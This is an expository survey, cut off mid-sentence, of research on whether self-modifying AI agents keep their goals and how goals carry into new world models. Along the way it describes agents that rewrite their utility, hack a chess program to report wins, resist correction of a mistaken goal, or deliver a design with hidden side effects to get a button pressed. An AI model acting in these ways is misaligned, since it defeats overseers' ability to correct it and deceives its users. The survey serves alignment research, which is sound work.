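The hedonistic agent rewrites itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy scores higher than this by the agent's own measure, even if the agent correctly foresees how it will behave afterwards. In the worst case, it then cares only about survival, like Ring and Orseau's agent with the box. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse to rewrite itself. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may wreck its own goal by accident.

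The proof for the realistic agent goes one step at a time. Suppose the current policy is optimal by the original function $u_1$, but a possible successor would act suboptimally by $u_1$ after some observation *e*. The agent gives every possible observation, including *e*, a positive probability, and after any other observation the successor does no better than the current policy would. The successor's expected value is therefore strictly lower, so an optimal agent won't install it. Any policy it does install must also be optimal by $u_1$, and the same argument applies at the next step.

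Hibbard proved only that some optimal policy leaves the utility function unchanged, which is also true of ignorant agents. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. It still allows harmless rewrites, such as one that makes the code run faster.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it set its own utility to 1. A realistic agent leaves the bug alone, because using it would make its later self play worse chess. But the theorem doesn't rule out the agent hacking the chess program to report wins, a weakness it shares with the observation-utility agents of the previous section. The model also keeps the sets of actions and observations fixed, so it doesn't cover a change of ontology.

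The guarantee can also work against the designers. If $u_1$ contains a mistake, a realistic agent will resist having it corrected. If the designers meant $u_1$ to change as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent will prefer to stop learning. The proof doesn't depend on what $u_1$ rewards, so it applies equally to the guard and to the forger, which prefers the faked footage.

### Small errors

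A realistic agent in this theorem always picks the option it values most. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked what happens when the agent's choice is slightly worse than that. They call an agent an ε-optimizer if its choice is worth at most *ε* less than the best one available.

Suppose that by step *t* the agent's rewrites have left it with a future worth *δ* less than it could have been. Seen from the first step, discounting has shrunk this loss to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. At the first step the agent can be wrong by at most *ε* in total, so $\gamma^{t-1}\delta\le\varepsilon$. Since an agent can never lose more than the largest possible total, 1/(1 − *γ*), this gives

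$$\delta\le\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With *γ* = 0.9, the largest possible total is 10. If *ε* is 0.01, the bound on the loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 the bound has reached 10, so it no longer rules out losing the whole total.

For example, a guard might work flawlessly for 66 steps and then rewrite itself into something worthless. It loses 10 at that point, but discounted to the first step, the loss is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0095, which is within its margin of error. A more patient guard, with *γ* = 0.99 and the same *ε*, is safer for longer because the bound doesn't reach the maximum until step 918.

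This is not a problem for someone who really cares that little about step 67. But designers often add a discount because planning far ahead is too hard to compute, and they will care what happens when step 67 arrives.

Limited knowledge has a different effect. Tětek and colleagues prove that if an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to *ε* at each step, it can lose at most 2*ε*/(1 − *γ*). With the same numbers, this limit is 0.2 at both step 1 and step 1,000. If its beliefs about what it will observe are off by 0.01, it can lose at most about 1.65, and this limit doesn't grow either. Such an agent rejects any rewrite that looks worse by its own slightly mistaken standards, so it keeps the mistake but doesn't add to it. This is reassuring only if the mistake is small. The forger's utility is wrong by 1 in the states that matter, so its limit is 20, which is twice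 the largest possible loss.

These are worst cases. The paper constructs agents that come close to the exponential bound, but gives no reason to think that typical agents would. It also assumes that the agent can modify itself without limit and has no owner who can step in. An agent that knew it was fallible might be more careful, though Tětek and colleagues point out that the same error would affect its thinking about the problem.

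### Proof before every rewrite

An agent that can't rely on its judgement might require proof before it rewrites itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own source code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. If its axioms about itself and its environment are true, the machine should never make a rewrite that lowers expected utility as measured by its current utility function.

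Useful proofs of this kind are hard to find, and today's coding agents that edit their own code don't use them. Their developers mostly favour versions that score well on software engineering benchmarks. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement. Neither the score nor that potential measures whether the agent still has the same goal.

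Proof is also difficult in principle when an agent must approve another reasoner. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes an agent that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied whether such an agent could trust its successors by proving things about them.

Suppose the guard acts only when it has a proof, in some formal system *T*, that the diamond will stay safe. It is thinking of building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same *T*. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the point of building a cleverer successor is that it will think of things the guard hasn't. But the guard can prove something general: whenever the successor acts, *T* proves that the action is safe. To approve the successor, it has to get from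 there to the conclusion that the action *is* safe. If *φ* stands for "this action is safe" and □*φ* for "*T* proves *φ*", the guard needs

$$\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$$

By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove □*φ* → *φ* only if it can also prove *φ*. So even though the guard already relies on *T* for everything it does, it can go from "*T* proves this action is safe" to "this action is safe" only if *T* already proves that the action is safe, and then it didn't need to trust the successor. If *T* proved □*φ* → *φ* for every statement *φ*, it would prove it for 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. A consistent guard therefore can't fully trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

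One way around this problem is to give the guard a stronger system, *T*₁, which adds the axiom that anything *T* proves is true (□*φ* → *φ*). The guard can then approve a successor that uses *T*, but not one that uses *T*₁. Each generation therefore has to reason in a weaker system than its parent, and a guard that starts ten levels above *T* has no levels left after ten generations.

A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggests checking the successor's rules instead of trusting its proofs. The guard would confirm that the successor takes no action without a proof of safety in *T*, and builds no successor that lacks these restrictions. This condition is syntactic and easy to check. But as the commenter recognises, the agents could then never improve their basic logic. And although the guard would know that its successor follows the same rule, it would still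 have no proof that following the rule keeps the diamond safe.

Agents that trust their later selves without a reason avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, but they can put off a task forever. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. Each day it reasons that it can rely on tomorrow's self to press the button, so it never does.

### Trust without certainty

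Löb's theorem is about proof, but Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that it doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. For this reason, a participant in *Seeking Collaborators*, a discussion of later work on tiling, had lost interest in the Löbian approach. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. By their definition, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the opportunity.

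Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy in advance. If every self-modifying policy has an ordinary counterpart with the same outward behaviour, and the agent expects equal utility from both, then no self-modifying policy can be strictly better than every ordinary one. Demski and colleagues find this proof unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one computation and never has to trust anybody.

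Another version chooses its response to each situation separately, knowing only that it will use the same rule in the others. This is closer to real trust, but the agent can settle for a worse outcome. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button, then forgets its choice and has to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it believes that it probably presses red the other time, it presses red this time too. An agent that does this would gain by rewriting itself to press green, so the theorem has to assume that such cases don't occur.

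The proof compares a rewrite with the best the agent could do without one. A rewrite that forces a certain response in a later situation is worth no more than the best pair of choices for the current and later situations. The agent expects its current rule to do at least as well in the later situation as any choice it could fix now, so it has no reason to prefer the rewrite.

The weak point is the agent's expectation about its own rule. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also assume that a rewrite changes exactly one response and can't force further rewrites, a restriction they call severe.

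*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption about the later choice. If the agent underestimates what its rule will achieve, it can prefer a rewrite by no more than the size of that error. As the agent learns, its average error tends to zero, and so does its average preference for rewriting. For this to happen, the agent must either keep exploring its environment or meet certain conditions on how its choices in different situations relate.

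This does not answer Tětek and colleagues. An average that tends to zero allows occasional mistakes, and the theorem still covers only rewrites that change a single response, whereas the guard that collapsed at step 67 changed everything it did from then on.

All the probabilities and expectations in *Understanding Trust* are the agent's own, so an agent that is badly wrong about the world can meet every condition and be just as unwilling to rewrite itself as one that is right.

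### Measuring drift

If nobody can prove that a goal will stay exactly the same, it may be enough to limit how far it moves. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that designers can simply lock a goal in place, because the adaptable parts of a system will often find ways round the fixed ones. He would instead give the system a further goal of changing its goals less and less. Let *G*(*t*) be its goals at time *t*, and let *d* measure how different two sets of goals are. Then for some fixed *c* below 1,

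$$d\big(G(t+N),\,G(t)\big)<c\;d\big(G(t),\,G(t-N)\big)$$

If each change to the system's goals were smaller than *c* times the one before, with *c* below 1, the total change would be limited. For example, if the first change has size 1 and *c* is one half, the later changes are smaller than 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the total stays below 2. In practice, Goertzel expects random disturbances to keep the goals fluctuating within a small range. He lists ways this could fail, such as the system spending too little effort on stability, or a rare shock changing its goals a lot at once.

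Goertzel also sketches an argument that such a system would approach the same long-run pattern of states and goals from any starting point. The guard and the forger would then end up with the same pattern, so at least one of them would lose its original goal. Shrinking changes don't imply this convergence, because if the guard and the forger never change their goals, both are perfectly stable but their goals never get closer to each other.

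More flexible versions of the scheme also let the system revise the measure *d*. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that something outside a modification must stay fixed for us to be able to say that the result is the same system. His test is whether updating the system and then sorting it into its parts gives the same result as sorting first and then updating. If it doesn't, the update has altered the distinctions that the system uses to describe itself. Revising *d* raises the same difficulty, because a change that is large by the old measure may be small by the new one. Goertzel proposes that the measure change only gradually, but many small revisions can add up.

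Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, measured drift in a working language model, Qwen3-8B. The model answered 189 questions in coding, mathematics and truthfulness, and revised its answers over as many as 20 rounds of feedback. Their Goal Drift Index compares each answer with the model's first one:

$$\text{GDI}=0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}}+0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}+0.21\,\Delta_{\text{format}}+0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}}$$

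The last term tracks shifts across many answers. The researchers fitted the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 to human judgements of drift on a small set of trial tasks. Average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in coding and from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics, but only from 0.678 to 0.704 in truthfulness. The index averaged between 0.32 and 0.36 in all three areas, below the threshold. But a low index did not mean that the model was behaving well, since its truthfulness answers broke the researchers' rules 170 times, including 91 fabrications.

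The index measures changes in text, despite its name. It will rise when a model corrects a bad first answer, but not when a model acquires a new goal and keeps writing the same sort of answers. Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that staying close to the starting point does not help if the model was misaligned to begin with.

### What a proof of correctness proves

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) concludes that proving the program correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

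To prove a program correct, somebody writes a specification of what it should do, and then proves that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. The specification can itself be wrong. Smith imagines a program that should split a number *C* into two factors, with the specification that *A* × *B* = *C*. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. When the programmer rules out 1 as a factor, it returns −1 and −14. Both answers satisfy the specification, but neither is what the programmer wanted.

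A more careful programmer could fix that. The moon is a harder problem because the program and the specification both rely on the same model of the world, and that model left out the moon. The proof relates the program to the model, not the model to the world, and Smith says there is no theory of that second relationship. Smith would rather call such proofs "relative consistency" than correctness. Running a simulation doesn't help, since it is also based on the model. The software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, whom the blogger egdaylight quotes, likewise says that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

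The theorems about self-modification are proofs of this kind, relating an agent's later versions to its present utility function and model. Smith notes that acting in the world can reveal a bad model, if the agent has adequate sensors and can survive its mistakes. But no camera frame will correct the guard whose wires the installer crossed. That guard could validly prove that every successor will send *bolt* when a thief appears, yet every successor would let the thief in because the wires are crossed. The theorems therefore guarantee only that the utility function will persist, whatever it is about.

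## Can a goal be carried into a new world model by matching structure?

A proof that an agent will keep its utility function is of little use if the function stops applying to anything. Suppose an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, and its new world model contains no atoms with definite positions and speeds. The goal is unchanged, but the agent can't use it to rate any outcome. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduces ontological crises with a similar example.

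An agent whose goal refers only to its own observations never has such a crisis, because the observations don't change when the model does. De Blanc rejects this solution because the designers care about the room and the agent might manipulate its observations. Another option is to let the agent adopt a new model only if it comes with a map back to the states of its original ontology. The goal then always applies, but the agent must reject a better model if nobody has supplied a map. De Blanc aims to compute the map from the two models themselves.

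### Mapping new states to old ones

De Blanc works with finite-state models. At each step the agent outputs a motor symbol, such as "left", the world enters a hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol. The new state depends only on the motor symbol and the previous state, and the sensor symbol depends only on the new state. A model therefore consists of a matrix $T^x$ for each motor symbol *x*, which gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix *A*, which gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state.

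The agent has an old model $O_0$ with a utility function on its states, and a new model $O_1$ without one. A map *φ* takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the probability-weighted average utility of the old states it maps to. If *φ* maps a new state to two old states with equal probability, and their utilities are 1 and 0, the new state's utility is 0.5.

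De Blanc requires that the structure of the two models alone determine *φ*, so the names of the states make no difference. If the models are isomorphic, *φ* should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, it should nearly be one. To measure this, de Blanc adds a map from the old states to the new ones, $\varphi^{-1}$, which need not be an exact inverse. Each model should then be able to stand in for the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, one can translate the new state into an old one, apply the action there, and translate the result back. The method looks for the pair of maps that makes these roundabout predictions as accurate as possible, by minimising

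$$\begin{aligned}
&\sum_{x}D\big(T_1^x\,\|\,\varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi\big)+D\big(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi\big)\\
+\;&\sum_{x}D\big(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi\,T_1^x\varphi^{-1}\big)+D\big(A_0\,\|\,A_1\varphi^{-1}\big)
\end{aligned}$$

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the columns of the matrices. For a true distribution *p* and a predicted distribution *q*, it equals $\sum p\ln(p/q)$. It is zero for a perfect prediction and infinite for one that rules out something that can happen. The top line measures how well the old model predicts the new one, and the bottom line measures the reverse. (In de Blanc's printed formula, the sensor terms contain an extra map that doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices, but the paper's text describes the comparison above.)

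### The corridor that grew

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from a random guess and keeps making small improvements. The search settled on several different local optima. In the best of ten runs, *φ* sent each cell of the new corridor to the old cells with these probabilities:

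| | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New cell 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| New cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new ends map to the old ends, the cells next to them map to their old counterparts, and the middle cell divides about evenly between the two old cells nearest to it. The old utilities were (0, 0, 0, 1), so the new ones are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the agent still walks to the right end. De Blanc considers this the most plausible answer, which seems right.

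In the new corridor, for example, stepping left from cell 5 leads to cell 4. To predict this with the old model, we first use *φ* to map new cell 5 to old cell 4. Stepping left from there leads to old cell 3, which $\varphi^{-1}$ maps to new cell 4 with probability 0.715. Because the correct cell gets a probability below 1, this step adds ln(1/0.715), or about 0.34, to the total. No map could bring the total down to zero, because the new corridor has five cells and the old one has only four. De Blanc remarks that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting state. This is true at the ends of the new corridor, but the middle cell maps back to itself only 28% of the time.

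### Turning the corridor around

De Blanc assumes that the agent's "embodiment" fixes its motor and sensor symbols, so "left" in the old model is also "left" in the new one. The following variation, which is not in de Blanc's paper, drops this assumption and lets the search also choose which old motor symbol corresponds to which new one, and likewise for the sensor symbols.

Reversing the four-cell corridor swaps cell 1 with cell 4 and cell 2 with cell 3. If we also swap "left" with "right", and the view from the left end with the view from the right end, the matrices are unchanged, so the reversal is a symmetry. Let *R* be the matrix that reverses the order of the four cells. Then $R\,T_0^R R=T_0^L$, where the superscripts $R$ and $L$ stand for stepping right and left.

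Take any map *φ* and compare it with its mirror image *Rφ*, using $\varphi^{-1}R$ for the way back and swapping both sets of symbols. To predict a step left in the new corridor, the mirrored map uses a step right in the old one:

$$\varphi^{-1}R\;T_0^{R}\;R\,\varphi=\varphi^{-1}\,T_0^{L}\,\varphi$$

The right-hand side is *φ*'s prediction for a step left. The reversals cancel in all the other terms too, so the two maps have exactly the same score. But *φ* gives the new cells the utilities (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), whereas *Rφ* gives them (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and an agent that uses *Rφ* walks to the left end. A better search would not help, because the maps are tied and the random starting guess determines which one the search finds. The goal can't break the tie either, because the new model has no utilities yet to compare with the old ones.

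Fixing either set of symbols breaks the symmetry. If the motor symbols keep their names, the mirrored map can still predict the views correctly by swapping the sensor symbols, but it wrongly predicts that stepping left from the right end leaves the agent where it is. If the sensor symbols keep their names, the map can predict the movements correctly by swapping the motor symbols, but it wrongly predicts that an agent at the right end will see the left end. Both errors greatly increase the divergence.

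So the method relies on structure only in the interface-fixed sense, in which the states can be relabelled but the actions and observations can't. As in the vault, the method fails if somebody crosses the wires. If they swapped both the motor wires and the wires for the two end views, the agent would stand at the left end while its model placed it at the right end. De Blanc leaves open what to do when somebody replaces an agent's sensors or motors.

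De Blanc also describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. Because some pair of maps always gets the best score, the method returns an answer even when nothing in the new model should count as the old goal. This problem doesn't arise in the corridor example because both corridors have a right end.

### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that this situation is common when an AI has to act on a person's values. Suppose you pay somebody to etch your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. You would be unhappy if your name were missing, but you might never find out if somebody removed the plaque at the last minute. Whether your name is on the plaque is a hidden variable in your model of the world, and your values depend on the variable itself rather than on your estimate of it. Wentworth's pointers problem is to find which variables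 in another model, if any, correspond to the hidden variables a person cares about.

Sometimes nothing in the new model matches the goal. For example, a person may want the ghosts of their ancestors to be at peace, but an AI whose model has no ghosts has nothing to work towards. Wentworth would want a matching method to report an error in such cases. In de Blanc's method, a high minimum score could serve as a warning, but de Blanc gives no threshold.

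Wentworth argues that telling an advanced AI in English what people care about isn't enough, because the AI also has to act on what it understands. Suppose training has taught an AI to get its user to press a button, and the user promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion generator. The AI may know exactly what the user wants and still deliver a design with side effects that the user won't notice until after pressing the button. A structural match could at most identify the right variable in the AI's model, and getting the AI to care about that variable is a separate problem.

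Abram Demski doubts that a general matching rule is desirable. An AI with a perfect utility function may still make plans its user would reject if it believes the moon is made of blue cheese. People also have ways of revising their values when something they cared about turns out not to exist, and Demski thinks an AI should learn which of these ways people would endorse on reflection. Two people with the same model of ghosts might then want different things after learning that ghosts don't exist, and the structure of their models couldn't determine which is right. Wentworth accepts that cases without a match need something like this, but expects them to be fairly rare.

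### Natural latents

Two people can agree in all their predictions while using completely different hidden variables to make them, a possibility that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one of them can be sure that a translation exists anyway. They call hidden variables "latents", and they imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models meet two conditions:

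- Alice and Bob agree about the observable data. They divide it into the same two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and give every possible outcome the same probability.
- In each model, the latent explains everything that the two parts have in common. Once you know the latent, $X_1$ gives you no further information about $X_2$. This is called mediation.

Alice's latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that you can work it out from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone. For example, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the detailed states of two distant regions of gas in a closed container. You can work out the temperature very precisely from either region, and once you know the temperature, the details of one region give you almost no information about the other. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

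Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If Alice's latent is natural, it can be read off from either $X_1$ or $X_2$, so the two parts share it. Anything they share has to pass through Bob's latent, so his latent determines hers. Conversely, Bob may use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because somebody who knows $X_1$ can't learn more about $X_2$ by looking at $X_1$ again. Alice's guarantee covers this case only if $X_1$ determines her latent. Bob could also use $X_2$, so $X_2$ must determine it too.

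The theorem tolerates small errors. If its conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent once Bob's is known is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Suppose the diamond is in the vault half the time, and two cameras are each wrong one time in ten, independently. The mediation error is zero, because the reports are independent given whether the diamond is there. The redundancy error is 0.47 bits, the uncertainty about the diamond that remains after seeing one report. The bound is therefore 0.94 bits, barely below the 1 bit of uncertainty somebody would have with no information. If the cameras are wrong one time in a hundred, the bound falls to 0.16 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend pooling many observations into two large batches, which helps as long as the errors are independent.

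A natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity that each part of the data determines on its own accounts for everything the parts have in common. Redundancy also limits which goals the theorem can help with. If the data are two sets of camera footage, each set alone must determine Alice's latent, so the latent can't distinguish the diamond from a fake that looks the same on camera.

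Alice could instead let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the arrangements of atoms in the two halves of the stone, since the theorem doesn't require them to be sensor readings. But Bob's model must then contain the same arrangements and predict them in the same way, so Alice and Bob must already have matched their terms for atoms. Their agreement about the data plays the same role as the fixed motor and sensor symbols in the corridor. The theorem extends a given translation of the observable quantities to hidden ones.

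### Matching without shared symbols

The corridor is ambiguous only because it is symmetrical. In a richer model, each state might relate to the others in a unique way, so its relations alone could identify it. Psychologists and machine learning researchers have tested how often this happens.

In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) first simulated concepts as points scattered at random on a plane. They made a copy in which every point was slightly displaced, and gave a program only the distances within each set. The program strengthens a match between two points if they lie at similar distances from points it has already matched, and weakens it if a rival match is strong. With displacements of 0.3%, it recovered all the matches in 92% of runs with 15 points, 74% of runs with five points and fewer than half of runs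 with three. More concepts made the task easier because each one then had more relations to identify it.

Goldstone and Rogosky point out that their program can show that Joan's concept of a mushroom corresponds to John's, but not what either concept refers to in the world. Matching therefore preserves whatever content the concepts already had. If an agent's old model was wrong about which end of the corridor was which, a perfect match would carry the mistake into the new model. In a later chapter, *Connecting concepts to the world and each other*, Goldstone, Feng and Rogosky (2005) treat both concepts' relations to each other and their connections to the outside world as sources of information for translating them.

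Real concepts behave similarly. *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (Roads and Love, 2019) compared two sets of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar things close together. One set was learned from text and the other from images. The researchers sampled many ways of matching the words to the pictured objects and checked whether the matchings that best preserved similarities were also the most accurate. The correlation between preserving similarities and accuracy was only 0.16 with 10 concepts, but it rose to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. Adding a third set, learned from sounds, helped most when there were few concepts.

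Even so, some wrong matchings preserved the similarities better than the correct one did. Roads and Love note that if *fox* and *rabbit* had swapped places in the text embedding, the best structural match would pair the word "fox" with pictures of rabbits. If all concepts were equally similar to each other, there would be no way to choose between matchings by structure, which is the most extreme form of the corridor's problem.

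### Translating between encoders

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, went beyond measuring similarity and built a working translator that converts one text encoder's embeddings into another's. A text encoder is a model that turns a passage of text into an embedding, and different encoders usually give the same passage quite different numbers. The translator was trained on a million embeddings from each of two encoders, with no passage in common, so the training data contained no examples of a correct translation. Training rewarded translations that looked like real embeddings from the other encoder, preserved the similarities between passages, and gave back the original embedding when translated back.

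Jha and colleagues tested the translator on 20 combinations of encoders. Depending on the combination, the candidate nearest to the translated embedding, out of 8,192, was the correct one 82–100% of the time. Encoders built on the same base model were often nearly compatible before translation, but accuracy covered the same range for encoders built on different base models. The translations also kept much of the meaning. For some combinations, another program could recover information from the translated embeddings of up to 80% of a sample of company emails.

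The translator did much worse on material unlike its training data. On medical records, its accuracy between encoders with different base models ranged from 1% to 60%. With CLIP, an encoder trained partly on images, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several training runs. Of the 15 translators they trained between two unrelated encoders, only three reached 80% accuracy within the time allowed.

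Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, achieved more stable results with a simpler method that is close in spirit to de Blanc's. It groups each encoder's embeddings into clusters, usually 20, and computes how similar the centre of each cluster is to every other. If $S^A$ and $S^B$ are these similarities for the two encoders, the method looks for the pairing *π* of clusters that maximises

$$\sum_{i,j}S^A_{ij}\,S^B_{\pi(i)\,\pi(j)}$$

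This sum does not depend on the clusters' subjects or names, so the search is only for an approximate isomorphism. The pairing gives a rough translation, which the method then refines. The final accuracy was 96–100% on the same 20 combinations, after less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. One pair of encoders often gave worse results until Dar raised the number of clusters to 30.

Dar could tell that the result was worse by checking it against the correct answers, which an agent with only the two models would not have. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) report average results because nobody can pick out the best run without some known pairs. They used a related method to match images with captions. For a typical image, about 15% of the wrong captions ranked ahead of the right one, compared with 50% for guessing and 0.06% for CLIP, which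 learned from 400 million captioned images. The match was good enough to get the broad type of scene right, but often not the details. Schnaus and colleagues add that there is currently no reliable way to tell from unpaired data whether two sets of embeddings are similar enough to match at all.

Combining several models makes matching much more reliable. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) found that matching one image encoder with one text encoder failed in 68 of 105 attempts (a failure meant that more than 5% of the captions ranked ahead of the right one). When they pooled seven image encoders and three text encoders before matching, none of the 105 attempts failed, and the average error fell from 14.6% to 1.0%. They also found that the score the matching procedure maximises can be high even when the matches are wrong, so they check each map against maps fitted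 to other encoders. This check works well if the maps go wrong in different ways. It would not help in the corridor, because maps that were all mirrored would agree perfectly.

### A shared world or shared records?

Roads and Love think that matching works because text, images and sounds are different views of the same reality. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, as described in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), is the bolder claim that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. If that is right, an AI's new model and its owner's old one should become easier to match as AI improves.

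The evidence for convergence between image and language models is mixed. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the models agree about broad classes but much less about which items within a class are most alike, and that a standard measure of agreement drops as the set of items grows. It also found that more capable language models no longer agree better with image models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that, among newer models, more capable language models still agree better with image models if the captions are clean and informative. But it also found that an image model and a language model agree substantially less than two models of the same kind.

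Any agreement could also come from shared records of the world. Text encoders learn from overlapping collections of text, and people chose what to write about, what to photograph and how to describe it. Two encoders might place *fox* near *rabbit* because foxes hunt rabbits or because the same stories mention both. None of these experiments separates the two explanations for text. Schnaus and colleagues also matched data that did not come from the internet, with an error of about 9% for two kinds of genetic measurement on blood cells and about 3% for brain scans from different people. This suggests that a common source can leave enough structure for matching without any shared text, though the common source for the brain scans includes similar brains as well as similar pictures.

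The matching algorithms use only internal relations, but on either explanation they succeed because something outside the two systems, the same world or the same library, shaped both sets of relations. An agent that upgrades its own model is in a better position than two unrelated encoders because it can use the same sensors, motors and memories before and after the upgrade.

The remaining difficulty is that goals often depend on fine distinctions, where matching is weakest. Roads and Love measured how much swapping two concepts worsens the fit of a correct matching. The fit worsened by 1.31% on average when the concepts came from different groups, such as a pear and a violin, but by only 0.16% when they came from the same group, such as a pear and an apple. A diamond and a good fake are more alike than a pear and an apple, so a matching that swapped them would fit almost as well as the correct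 one.

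## Can symmetry conditions stop an agent from reinterpreting its goal?

If a diamond and a good fake are almost interchangeable in an agent's new world model, the agent may have some freedom to choose which one its old goal refers to, and could pick whichever is easier to provide. De Blanc's method searches for the best translation of a goal. In Structural Alignment, David McFadzean instead tries to rule out bad translations, using conditions that mention only the agent's internal structure.

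The goal in de Blanc's temperature example lost its terms when the model changed. McFadzean's *Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025) gives a case in which a term splits instead. In 1950, doctors treated cancer as a single disease. Biologists have since found hundreds of distinct ways for cells and genes to fail, and the old goal of curing cancer doesn't specify how to weigh them against one another. Better predictions don't help, because "Prediction constrains what will happen, not what counts". McFadzean concludes that a goal with a stable meaning must rely on something besides intelligence, such as a privileged ontology, an external anchor or, as in Structural Alignment, a rule about how interpretations may change.

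The papers are independent work from December 2025 and list ChatGPT 5.2 as a co-author. *Axionic Papers*, a set of study notes by an AI system, summarises them and names the Axionic Agency Lab as the authoritative source. The definitions and proofs below follow those notes. Nobody outside the project seems to have published a response. *Alignment Through Competing Lenses* (2025) answers criticisms from the perspectives of five schools of alignment research, but McFadzean wrote both the criticisms and the answers.

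### Goals as constraints

*Formalizing RSI via Semantic Gauge Structure* (McFadzean, 2025) treats a goal as a set of constraints that a situation can satisfy or violate. It defines a constraint system as a triple *C* = (*V*, *E*, Λ). *V* is a set of roles, such as "the thing to be guarded". *E* is a set of constraints, each of which links some of the roles, and Λ contains the rules that determine which role values satisfy each constraint. The agent's model supplies a set Ω of possible situations. Each situation *w* gives every role a value, and Viol(*w*) is the set of constraints that those values violate. The satisfaction region *S* is the set of situations for which Viol(*w*) is empty.

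*Candidate Semantic Invariants* (2025) allows a condition on such a system to mention relations among constraints and facts about what would happen in other circumstances, but not particular things (such as humans or "this system") or authorities for the agent to consult. McFadzean started with six candidate conditions and kept two, both structural.

### No new symmetries

A relabelling *g* of the roles preserves meaning if it keeps the links between them intact and doesn't change which constraints any situation violates, so that Viol(*w*) = Viol(*g*·*w*) for every situation *w*. These relabellings form a group, Gauge(*C*). The name comes from physics, where a gauge transformation changes the description of a system but not its physical state.

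The blog version of *Structural Alignment* (2025) has an example in which an agent must protect Alice and protect Bob. Swapping the two roles does not preserve meaning, because a situation in which only Alice is hurt violates one constraint before the swap and the other one after it. Now suppose the agent learns some chemistry and merges both constraints into "protect carbon-based matter". Alice and Bob become interchangeable, so the swap is a new symmetry. McFadzean's Refinement Symmetry Invariant forbids this. If a refinement *R* of the agent's model turns *C* into *C′*, then

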